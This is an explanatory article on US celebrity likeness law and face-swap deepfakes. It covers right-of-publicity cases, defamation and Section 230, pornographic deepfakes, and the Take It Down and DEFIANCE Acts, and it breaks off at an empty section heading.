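# Celebrity likeness rights and face-swap videos

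## What the law protected before face-swap videos

Celebrity likeness rights let well-known people control who uses their face, voice and name, and for what. In the United States, most of these rights fall under the right of publicity, which many states recognize. It lets people stop others from using their name, face or voice for commercial gain without consent. A likeness is any recognizable image of a person, whether a photograph, a drawing or a computer-generated image.

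In late 2017 a Reddit user with the name "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. The word "deepfake" comes from that username and now means any realistic video, image or recording that someone has made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. Face-swap videos are deepfakes that put one person's face in place of another's and keep the original movement and expression. No American legislature had written a statute specifically for them, so lawyers started from older cases, which involved chewing gum, car commercials and a human cannonball.

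### How the software worked

The Reddit user's program used an autoencoder, a type of neural network with two halves. The encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of the image from that list. *MesoNet* (2018), a paper on detecting forged faces, describes a version in which the encoder takes a face of 64 by 64 pixels in three colors, or 12,288 numbers, and reduces it to 1,024 numbers.

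Face-swap software trains two autoencoders that share an encoder, E. One decoder, C, draws the celebrity, and the other, P, draws the performer in the original footage. Training adjusts all three until C(E(x)) reproduces any picture x of the celebrity and P(E(y)) reproduces any picture y of the performer. Because E has to encode both faces, it learns the features they have in common, such as the tilt of the head or an open mouth, while each decoder learns the details of one face. To make the swap, the user feeds in a frame y of the performer and rebuilds it with the celebrity's decoder. The result, C(E(y)), is the celebrity's face with the performer's expression. The software does this for every frame and blends each new face back into the picture.

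*The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020), a survey of the field, found several open-source tools on GitHub that built on the Reddit user's network. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) notes a practical limitation of the method, which had to be trained afresh for each pair of faces. Training required many pictures of both people, so actors were easy targets. Most private people in 2017 had some holiday photos online, but a film actor had hours of sharp, well-lit footage from many angles and in many moods, plus an audience that would recognize the result.

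### From hurt feelings to money

The right of publicity grew out of the right of privacy, and the two still overlap. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had used on advertising posters without asking her. The public was furious. As the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, recounted in *Lahiri v. Daily Mirror Inc.* (1937), the legislature responded directly by enacting sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. These sections forbade using a person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

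A privacy right suits someone like Roberson, who never wanted to be on a poster. It works less well for someone who is willing to appear on one and objects only to not being paid.

Haelan Laboratories had contracts with baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs to sell its chewing gum. Its rival Topps got players to sign with it too, and Haelan sued. Topps argued that Haelan had no claim because the New York statute gave a player only a personal right not to have his feelings hurt. Since he could not transfer that right, Topps said, his contract with Haelan was just a promise not to complain. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this argument in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953). Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a man also has a right in "the publicity value of his photograph," which he can grant to a single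 buyer, and suggested calling it a "right of publicity." Frank reasoned that exposure did not hurt actors and ballplayers, but losing the income from it would, and that the right would bring in little money unless a player could stop other advertisers from using his photograph.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the new right of publicity in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed an act of about fifteen seconds in which he was shot from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away. At an Ohio county fair in 1972, he asked a television reporter not to film it. The reporter taped the whole act the next day on his producer's instructions, and the station showed it on the eleven o'clock news with favorable commentary. Ohio's highest court accepted that Zacchini had a right of publicity but held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast. The Supreme Court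 reversed, five to four. The majority reasoned that people who can watch the act at home for free are less willing to pay to see it at the fair. It compared the state's interest to the one behind patents and copyrights, which reward effort and have little to do with feelings or reputation. It also wrote that in a publicity case "the only question is who gets to do the publishing," so protecting the performer would deprive the public of little.

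Zacchini gives an actor limited help in a face-swap case. The majority called his claim perhaps the strongest kind there is, because the station took the very activity that had made him famous. An actor can make a similar argument against software that produces new performances with her face. But the station broadcast Zacchini's own act in full, and the majority remarked that a news report on the act, even with his picture, would have been "a very different case." A face-swap puts the actor's face on someone else's performance, and the opinion does not settle whether that is closer to taking the act or to showing the picture.

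### What a plaintiff had to prove

Ordinary claims depend on state law, and the two states that matter most for entertainers differ. In California, section 3344 of the California Civil Code covers a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness." The plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly used one of these without prior consent, either on or in products or to advertise or sell something, and that the use caused injury. A plaintiff who wins gets $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any further profits from the use. To establish those profits, the plaintiff only has to prove the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant must prove the expenses. A court may add punitive damages. The losing side pays the winner's attorney's fees, which makes a doubtful claim financially risky for a celebrity.

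The exceptions are broad. No one needs consent for a use in connection with news, public affairs, a sports broadcast or a political campaign. Paid advertising around a piece of material also does not make the material itself an advertisement. Whether consent is required depends on how directly the use of the person's face is connected with the sponsorship, which is a question of fact. Under that rule, a commercial that happens to run before a face-swap clip would not be enough to require consent.

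Most of this was in place before 2018, and lawmakers have since changed the procedure more than the substance. SB 683, which became law on October 10, 2025, normally gives someone two business days to comply when a court orders them to take down a person's likeness under section 3344, according to CalMatters' *SB 683* (2025). A more ambitious bill would have made "voice or likeness" in section 3344 include a digital replica, according to *SB 11*, a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. "Digital replica" is the statutory term for a realistic computer-made imitation of a real person giving a performance they never gave. The governor vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, and section 3344 still does not mention digital replicas. LegiScan's *CA SB11* (2025), a legislative tracker entry, lists the veto as sustained the following March.

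California also has a common-law right of publicity, which judges have developed case by case. The usual list of elements comes from a 1983 suit by Clint Eastwood: use of the plaintiff's identity, appropriation of name or likeness to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise," lack of consent, and injury. The words "or otherwise" leave more room than the statute does for a claim against a defendant who was not selling anything.

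New York protects likeness rights only by statute. Under section 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, a person can sue anyone who uses their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within the state "for advertising purposes or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. The court can stop the use and award damages, and a jury can add exemplary damages if the defendant acted knowingly. Section 50 makes the same conduct a misdemeanor, but it covers only "any living person," a limit that came to matter once producers began casting dead actors. In 2020, an appeals court dismissed a common-law publicity claim that a plaintiff had tried to add to a lawsuit over an advertising campaign. The court held that the right in New York is "exclusively statutory," according to the New York Appellate Digest (2020), although the judges in *Haelan* had believed they were applying New York law.

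Section 51 was also worded more narrowly when face-swaps first appeared. Its 2014 text covered a "name, portrait, picture or voice" and did not mention likeness. Lindsay Lohan had already tested whether it covered computer-made images by suing the makers of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* over a character she believed depicted her. An appeals court held that the statute did not apply, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Alleged Depictions of Plaintiffs in a Video Game Not Prohibited*. New York's highest court upheld the result in 2018 because the character was not recognizably Lohan. However, the court accepted that a computer-made figure can be a "portrait," which helps anyone whose face a program has copied closely.

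A car company that put an actor's face on a stand-in for a commercial would have faced liability in either state. The statutes gave the actor very little protection against a hobbyist who swapped the same face into a film scene and posted it for free, because the hobbyist was not advertising or selling anything.

### A sound-alike singer and a robot in a wig

In advertising cases, California's common law could reach surprisingly far. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, was making commercials with songs of the seventies and called Bette Midler's manager, who declined when he learned the request was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record of "Do You Want To Dance" as she could. Hedwig's imitation fooled her own friends.

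Copyright law did not help Midler, because the agency had a license for the song and copyright does not stop one singer from imitating another's recording. Section 3344 did not help her either, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's and the Ninth Circuit, in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), read "likeness" to mean a visual image. But the court let her proceed at common law. It reasoned that her voice must have had value, since the agency had tried to hire her and then gone to such trouble to copy her. The court limited its holding to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

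Four years later the same court went further in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992). One of Samsung's humorous advertisements set in the future showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry beside the *Wheel of Fortune* game board, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Unlike the other celebrities in the campaign, Vanna White, the show's hostess, had neither consented nor been paid. The Ninth Circuit held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but that a jury could find that Samsung had taken her identity at common law. The majority said that a list of forbidden methods would only invite clever advertisers to find others. It gave the example of a bald robot in a red number 23 basketball uniform, dunking with its tongue out, which sports fans would recognize as Michael Jordan without seeing his name.

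Both women collected damages, and the University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law, lists the final awards as $400,000 for Midler and $403,000 for White.

Judge Alex Kozinski thought the White decision was a disaster, and his dissent when the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 1993 has remained influential. He wrote that the majority had made it a wrong merely "to remind the public of a celebrity." He argued that the game board made people think of White, and that they would still think of her if a monkey in a wig stood beside it. The decision therefore gave her a right in what she did for a living, which is much broader than a right in her face. This new right lacked copyright's limits, such as fair use and the freedom to borrow ideas. It also interfered with copyright, since nobody can parody *Star Wars* without evoking Mark Hamill and Carrie Fisher. And because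 a state's publicity law follows its residents, an advertiser in Florida might have to pay a Reno news anchor it had never heard of because the anchor lived in California.

Most of that objection does not apply to face-swaps, because Kozinski was defending people who call a celebrity to mind without using her face. The majority contrasted Samsung's robot with "a manikin molded to White's precise features," which is close to what face-swap software produces. But Kozinski also doubted that even a right limited to name and likeness could survive under the First Amendment without an exception for parody. That doubt applies fully to face-swaps, since many of them are jokes.

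### What a label changes

A commercial that uses an actor's face can infringe the right of publicity even if the words "this is a deepfake" stay on screen throughout, because the right applies whether or not viewers are fooled. A celebrity's other possible claims depend, in different ways, on what viewers believe.

False endorsement is the claim closest to publicity law. *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, a section of the federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, allows suits against anyone who uses a name, symbol or misleading representation in connection with goods or services in a way "likely to cause confusion" about whether a person is affiliated with them or approves of them. Courts weigh factors including the plaintiff's fame, how carefully buyers choose, whether anyone was actually confused, and the defendant's intent. The singer Tom Waits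 won claims for false endorsement and misappropriation of his voice after a Doritos radio commercial imitated his raspy singing. The Ninth Circuit reviewed a $2.6 million verdict in the case, which included punitive damages and attorney's fees.

Labeling a video as fake weakens a false endorsement claim but does not necessarily end it. Nobody mistook the robot in Samsung's ad for Vanna White, but the Ninth Circuit still sent her Lanham Act claim to a jury because readers might have thought Samsung had paid her for the ad. Viewers who see the label "This video is fake" learn that the actor did not perform in it, but they may still think she approved it. The claim fails if the video involves no goods, services or commercial activity that she could seem to endorse.

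Defamation law protects reputation. The plaintiff must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to others and that it damaged her reputation. If she is a public figure, as nearly every celebrity is, she must also show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A video can make a statement of fact without narration. If it shows her taking a bribe, viewers conclude that she took one. A clear label saying the video is fake prevents that conclusion and removes most of the basis for a claim. But labels are easy to remove, and someone who crops one out and passes the clip on as real is in a much worse legal position than the person who made and labeled it.

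False light is a privacy claim over a misleading portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it does not damage the subject's reputation. California recognizes the claim, but New York does not treat it as a separate one. In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), a family sued over a *Life* magazine article that linked a new play to their past and got the facts wrong. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution required proof that the magazine knew the article was false or was reckless about its truth. EFF, a digital-rights group, says a false light plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended the audience to believe what it saw. Labeling a video as fake is good evidence that its maker did not intend this.

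Existing law barely covered the videos that started the issue, which were pornographic face-swaps marked as fake and posted for free. Viewers knew they were false, and they advertised nothing. The websites that hosted them were mostly protected too. A Lawfare essay explains that Section 230 shields online services from liability for most wrongs their users commit.

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how serious the gap is. EFF doubted the need for new laws and noted that a maker who sells deepfakes, or otherwise benefits from them, may already face publicity claims. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 1 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2024), found enough gaps in existing law to recommend a new federal statute. The journalist Julia Angwin, lead plaintiff in a suit against the writing-software company Grammarly, concedes that she has a publicity claim but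 still thinks generative AI calls for new law. Another Lawfare essay treats her case as a sign that the existing right is adequate. The argument for existing law is strongest in cases like hers, where the defendant is a company with a product, and weakens as the defendant's financial gain shrinks.

### Free speech and the early exit

A court that awards damages for a video is penalizing speech, so all of these claims must comply with the First Amendment. Advertisements generally get less protection, while news, commentary and expressive works such as films, books and songs get a great deal. The *Midler* court distinguished uses by their purpose, treating "informative or cultural" uses as immune but not those that merely exploit the person. Many works do both, and California's courts later devised the transformative use test, under which judges decide whether a work adds enough to a celebrity's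 likeness to count as free speech. The First Amendment also limits new statutes. Spivak (2019), in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, concluded that lawmakers could not regulate deepfakes consistently with the First Amendment, and turned to defamation, privacy and publicity claims as possible remedies.

In California, a defendant can often raise the free-speech defense within weeks of the complaint by filing an anti-SLAPP motion. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation," a suit meant to wear a critic down with legal costs. Under a 1992 statute, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, which is seldom difficult for a film or satirical video about a famous person. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, or the judge strikes the claim. To meet this standard, the plaintiff needs a legally sound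 claim and enough evidence to support a verdict if a jury believed it. The judge does not decide which side's witnesses are telling the truth.

Filing the motion normally halts discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses, so a celebrity may have to prove that a producer acted recklessly before seeing any of the producer's emails. A defendant who wins the motion recovers attorney's fees. A defendant who loses can appeal immediately in the state courts, which usually pauses the case. The legislature exempted much ordinary advertising from the procedure in 2003. New York's version was narrow until November 2020, when the state extended it to speech on any matter of public interest.

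## Actresses' faces in pornographic videos

The Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted his first videos in r/CelebFakes, a forum where people had shared Photoshopped nudes of famous women for years. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, found him there in December 2017. Over the following weeks his fans set up r/deepfakes, according to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), but Anderson, an engineer at Stanford, dates the forum to November 2. In mid-January 2018 its members produced FakeApp, a program that made face-swapping much easier, and Vice's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* describes a flood of amateur videos after that.

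The platforms responded within weeks, though no court had ordered them to. The chat service Discord shut down a channel spreading the videos, and Gfycat, where many of the Reddit users stored their clips, began deleting them, as Naked Security's *Deepfakes AI porn GIFs purged from Gfycat platform* reported. Pornhub and Twitter then announced bans. On February 7 Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and closed r/deepfakes, which had nearly 90,000 subscribers. It also closed r/CelebFakes but left up the forums for non-pornographic face-swaps. Some members had expected to be safe because Reddit only linked to the videos.

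After individual companies banned deepfakes, discussion boards such as 8chan and Voat soon had forums for them, and new websites carried nothing else. The owner of one such site told the Washington Post that it drew more than 20,000 viewers a day and made a modest profit from advertising. He thought celebrities' fame, and the number of public pictures of them, made them fair game. Some videos also got past the bans. A pornographic face-swap of the media critic Anita Sarkeesian got more than 30,000 views on Pornhub in 2018, according to *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women*, a Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

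Scarlett Johansson gave the Post a statement for that story at the end of December 2018. Over the previous year, people had put her face into dozens of sex scenes. One video, which its poster passed off as "leaked" footage, had more than 1.5 million views on a major pornography site. She called trying to protect oneself from the internet "basically a lost cause" and described legal action as useless, partly because image rights and copyright laws differ between countries. Forbes had ranked her as the world's highest-paid actress that year, so her objection was not about legal fees.

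### What Deeptrace counted

Lawmakers and journalists most often quoted figures from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly double the number seven months earlier. Pornography made up 96% of them. On the four largest sites devoted to deepfake pornography, videos of hundreds of female celebrities had drawn more than 134 million views.

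Researcher Henry Ajder and his team used automated scraping tools and other methods to search Reddit, 4chan, 8chan, Voat and many other sites. Every pornographic deepfake they found was of a woman, while women were the subjects of only 39% of the non-pornographic deepfakes they analyzed on YouTube, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

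The team mostly skipped the dark web and rarely looked beyond English-language sites. It could not count videos that people shared privately, which is how many fakes of classmates and co-workers spread. The 96% figure therefore covers only what one company could find on the open, English-language web in 2019, and relying on forums known for pornography would tend to raise it. Two outside researchers interviewed by IEEE Spectrum wanted a university to repeat the work with peer review. Still, no plausible correction would make face-swapping in 2019 mainly political or comic.

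Deeptrace's count is weaker evidence of where the makers lived. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) reported that most of the content came from China and South Korea, while many of the targets were British and American actresses, followed by K-pop singers. In its own summary, Deeptrace claimed only that web users in those two countries contributed significantly to creating and using the tools. Either way, an American actress could expect some of the people she wanted to sue to live outside the United States.

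### Claims against the maker

If an actress knows who made a video, her most obvious claim is under the right of publicity. But a free clip has no clear commercial use, so the New York and California statutes largely don't cover it. California's common-law right is more promising because it covers an advantage gained "commercially or otherwise," and a lawyer could argue that attention and status in an online forum are advantages.

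An actress's claim is stronger when the maker charged for the video, because he has put her face into a product and she could claim his profits. But makers who worked to order told the Post that the going rate was about $20 a video, and profits at that price would not cover an hour of a lawyer's fees. The websites earned more, and Ajder noted that all the deepfake pornography sites he studied carried advertising. But section 3344 does not treat material as commercial merely because it appears alongside paid advertising, and Section 230 gives websites a second defense.

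The maker of a video could also raise a First Amendment defense. *Fake Porn Videos Are Terrorizing Women* (Roberts, 2019) reports that Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who has written a book on the right of publicity, expected most judges to have little sympathy for that defense in a pornography case, especially if the woman was not famous. A celebrity's position is less certain because courts in different parts of the country apply different free-speech tests to publicity claims.

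A defamation claim fits the "leaked" Johansson video well, because whoever wrote that description falsely told viewers that she had taken part. As a public figure, she would have to prove that the writer knew the description was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This is easy to prove against the person who made the swap, but harder against someone who found the clip elsewhere and believed the title.

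Most of the early videos did not pretend to be real. They appeared in forums named for fakes, where the skill of the forgery was the attraction, so claims for defamation and false light would probably fail. The actress might sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim for outrageous conduct, but the defendant would cite *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a preacher's award over a mock advertisement, labeled as a parody, in which he described having sex with his mother. The Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. The actress could answer that the advertisement ridiculed a man for his public role, whereas a face-swap in a sex scene is usually not a comment on her. That argument is reasonable, but she would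 have to pay for a lawsuit without knowing whether a judge would accept it.

Privacy law has the opposite problem. A person can sue someone who publishes her real private pictures, but a face-swap reveals nothing real about her, since the body belongs to someone else. TheWrap, an entertainment news site, summarized a point Wired had made earlier in 2018, that the videos are protected because they are fake. Most of the "revenge porn" statutes that 41 states had passed by January 2019 had the same gap, because legislators had written them for genuine pictures spread by a former partner. In 2016, prosecutors improvised by charging a California man with eleven counts of identity theft for allegedly putting his ex-wife's face into pornographic images.

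Copyright looked attractive because websites take it seriously. Under the federal notice-and-takedown system, a site that stores users' uploads can avoid liability by promptly removing material when the copyright owner complains. But an actress seldom owns anything in the video. The pornography studio normally owns the scene, which the face-swap reproduces almost whole, and film studios and photographers own most of the pictures used to train the software. A selfie belongs to the person who took it, so a woman may own some of the photos a harasser collected from her Facebook page. But the finished video need not contain a recognizable copy of any single photo, because the decoder builds a new face from hundreds of them.

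An actress does not own the copyright in her film performance. Cindy Lee Garcia acted briefly in what she thought was an adventure movie, but the producer dubbed over her lines and used the footage in an anti-Islamic video that brought her death threats. She asked the courts to order Google to remove the video from YouTube, arguing that she held a copyright in her acting. The full Ninth Circuit acknowledged the threats but rejected her argument in *Garcia v. Google* (2015). An actress in a face-swap has an even weaker claim, because she gave no performance. The studio that owns the sex scene could send a valid takedown notice, but it has no duty to. She cannot send one in its name, because the sender must state under penalty of perjury that they have the owner's authority.

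### Finding the maker

To identify an anonymous maker, a plaintiff who has only his username can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena. The website hands over the internet address from which he posted, and she uses a second subpoena to learn from the internet provider which customer had that address. Because the Constitution protects anonymous speech, many courts require evidence that her claim is sound before they allow a subpoena. This method fails if the website kept no records or the maker hid his address.

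One woman in the Post's story wanted to sue the man who had commissioned a video of her. He had supplied 491 photos of her face and received the video two days later. By the time she looked for him, he had deleted his posts and his account was gone.

If the maker of a video lives abroad, an American court needs a basis for jurisdiction over him, such as conduct aimed at the state where the actress is suing. If he ignores the case, she can win by default, but she must then persuade a court in his country to enforce the judgment, and that court may view the video or American damages differently. Charlotte Laws, who campaigned for laws against revenge porn after a website posted pictures of her daughter, told Roberts that such a lawsuit typically cost $50,000. Defendants often had no money to pay it back. Johansson was right to be pessimistic about this, and better definitions of publicity or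 defamation would not have removed these obstacles.

### Section 230 and the websites

A website is easier to find than its users and usually has more money, but Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, limits suits against it. The law provides that no provider or user of an online service is to be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. While a newspaper that prints a libelous letter can be liable along with the letter's author, a website that carries a libelous post generally cannot be, even after the victim complains, as long as it did not help create the post.

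Because Section 230 covers "users," it also protects people who repost material. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who reposted someone else's defamatory article was immune. By that reasoning, a fan who only reposts a face-swap has a defense to a defamation claim, but one who adds the title "leaked" can be held liable for the title because he wrote it.

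Section 230, however, does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property," which is why copyright notices work. An actress can sue the website over the face-swap if a state's right of publicity counts as intellectual property; otherwise, Section 230 blocks the suit. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed on whether it counts.

In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued companies that hosted websites and processed payments for them, because the sites had posted its pictures without permission. Many of the magazine's models had assigned it their publicity rights. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, read Section 230's exception for "intellectual property" to cover only federal intellectual property. The court reasoned that state laws in this area differ widely in what they protect and why, while a website is open to readers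 in every state. If any state could use the exception by labeling a right as property, the strictest state would set the rules for the whole country, which Congress had passed Section 230 to prevent.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A convenience store's security camera had photographed Karen Hepp, a television newscaster in Philadelphia, and the picture circulated online, including in a dating service's advertisement on Facebook. The court held, by two votes to one, that her publicity claim under Pennsylvania law fell within the exception. The majority pointed out that Congress wrote "any law" in the exception but wrote "Federal" or "State" in neighboring provisions when it meant only one of them. The majority also doubted that the policy behind Section 230 favored only immunity, since property rights, including those that states create,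 help markets work.

The Third Circuit's reading fits the statute's words better. The Ninth Circuit's worry about fifty sets of rules is valid, but it is a reason to amend the statute. Still, *Hepp* would have done little for the actresses of 2018. The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. It concerned a Pennsylvania right that protects the commercial value of a person's identity, and the picture had appeared in an advertisement. They did not decide whether other states' publicity laws count as intellectual property. Hepp had also sued Reddit and the image host Imgur over posts that were not advertisements, but the court dismissed both companies because Pennsylvania lacked jurisdiction over them.

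Whether a likeness right is based on privacy or intellectual property law can affect whether Section 230 protects a website from a claim. In *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre USA* (2023), a model sued several retailers, including Amazon, over product listings that used her picture. A federal judge in New York held that sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law protect privacy and are not intellectual property law, so Section 230 shielded the retailers. An actress who sued a website under those sections would face that ruling before a court considered whether free pornography counts as "trade."

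### Leaving publicity law behind

Legislators could avoid the commercial-use problem by passing laws that did not require commercial use, and Virginia did so first. Since 2014, the state had made it a crime to maliciously spread nude pictures of another person without authority and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. An amendment that took effect on July 1, 2019 extended "another person" to someone whose image the maker used to create or alter a picture, provided the maker meant to depict a real person and viewers can recognize her. The offense carries up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $2,500.

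The amendment closed the gap for fakes that put a person's face on someone else's body, but it kept the requirement of intent. That requirement fits an ex-husband who mails a fake to his former wife's employer, but not the r/deepfakes hobbyist, who could say, often truthfully, that he admired the actress and hoped she would never see the video.

California's AB 602, which the governor signed in October 2019, lets a victim sue anyone who creates and intentionally discloses sexually explicit material that uses digital technology to make her appear to give a performance she did not give, if that person knew or should have known that she did not consent. She can also sue someone who discloses a video that another person made, but she must then show that the discloser actually knew she did not consent. A label saying that the video is fake defeats a defamation claim, but it is no defense under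 AB 602. The statute exempts material of legitimate public concern, works of political or newsworthy value, and commentary and criticism, but a video is not newsworthy merely because the woman in it is a public figure.

An actress who sues under California law can recover the maker's gains and her own losses, including emotional distress. The law originally let her choose instead an award of $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the maker acted with malice. A 2025 amendment, AB 621, raised those maximums and extended liability to people who knowingly help others distribute the material. New York created its own right to sue in 2020, under section 52-c of its Civil Rights Law.

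These laws made pornographic face-swaps a legal wrong even when they were free and labeled as fake. But the laws did not help victims identify anonymous makers, and a state law cannot override Section 230, so a site that merely stored its users' videos still had a strong defense. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the best-known sites, closed in May 2025 after announcing that a critical service provider had terminated its service.

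### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19. The act contains criminal provisions and rules for platforms.

The criminal part makes it a federal offense to knowingly publish an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without her consent. A digital forgery is a computer-made or altered picture that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from a real one. Many of the glitchy face-swaps of early 2018 would not have met that definition. A defendant may also argue that a prominent "fake" label counts as part of the picture and so lets viewers tell it from a real one, an argument AB 602 rules out. The forgery must not be a matter of public concern or show something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The publisher must either intend harm or cause it, including psychological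 harm, so a hobbyist who publishes a forgery out of admiration can be guilty if it harms her. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture is of a minor.

The Act's rules for platforms set up a takedown procedure modeled on copyright law. The person in the picture, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that gives its location and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must then remove the picture and known identical copies within 48 hours. She does not have to own the footage, find the maker or prove commercial use. The duty covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for user content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, and victims cannot sue a platform under the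 Act.

Platforms had a year to prepare before the FTC (2026) began enforcement on May 19, 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. The week before, its chairman had written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. Within days of starting enforcement, the FTC (2026) also warned twelve companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told these companies that they appeared to have no removal process and threatened civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

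The Justice Department seized the domains of websites that published forged nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The first sentencing under the Take It Down Act came in September 2026, when James Strahler received fifteen years. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that his crimes involved real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's own maximums are two and three years, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who only posts celebrity face-swaps can expect.

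Most of the speech objections concern the 48-hour removal deadline. EFF argued before the Act passed that platforms would not have time to check whether a request was genuine and would delete lawful material to be safe. The Act does encourage this, because a platform that wrongly refuses a request risks a penalty, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from liability, as Mondaq, a legal news service, notes. President Trump gave the critics an example in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

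In 2019, law professor Annemarie Bridy told Roberts that the harm from pornographic deepfakes justified a quick remedy, but that a new takedown law would also need an immediate right of appeal and safeguards against abusive notices, because companies and individuals had misused copyright notices to remove criticism. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice to have it restored, but the Take It Down Act has no such procedure and no specific penalty for a false request. Platforms can offer appeals voluntarily, and Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* urges them to design their systems with all users' rights in mind. The Act does not require platforms to publish evidence of how much lawful material they have removed.

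The criminal part is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge because it is limited to sexual images and exempts matters of public concern, much as Roberts's 2019 analysis recommended. Laws aimed at the tools are more vulnerable. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Minnesota ban on nudification technology. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026) criticized such apps but thought the ban was so overbroad that xAI had a good First Amendment case.

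### The DEFIANCE Act

A victim can now get a video removed and can hope for a prosecution, but federal law still gives her no damages for a fake. Since 2022, people have been able to sue in federal court over real intimate images disclosed without their consent. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to sexually explicit deepfakes. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks legislators' positions on the bill, the victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the fake, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly disregarded that she had not consented. Labeling the fake as such would not exempt it. She could collect either $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, or her actual damages and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue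 from when she discovered the image or turned eighteen, whichever came later, and could use a pseudonym.

That would make a case worth a lawyer's time, which a case over a $20 video never was under publicity law. Covering people who commission fakes also matters because the man with the 491 photos did not make the video himself, though she would still have to find him before she could sue.

The DEFIANCE Act has drawn less opposition from speech groups than the Take It Down Act did, because it creates no takedown system. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, endorsed an earlier version in 2024. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, describes the bill as specific enough to keep online speech safe from censorship. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that under the earlier version, platforms trying in good faith to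 remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, interprets the current bill as targeting the people who make and spread the images, not the platforms that carry them. The bill's requirement of knowledge or recklessness supports that interpretation, and a platform could still raise Section 230 as a defense.

The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed the current version on January 13, 2026, and it has been in the House since. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed another outlet's report, based on unnamed sources, that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny a victory to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, one of its sponsors, before a possible presidential run. On November 17, Paris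 Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill the same week. As of December 2, the House had not voted, and if it adjourns without doing so, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress.

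## Olivia de Havilland's lawsuit over a television portrayal

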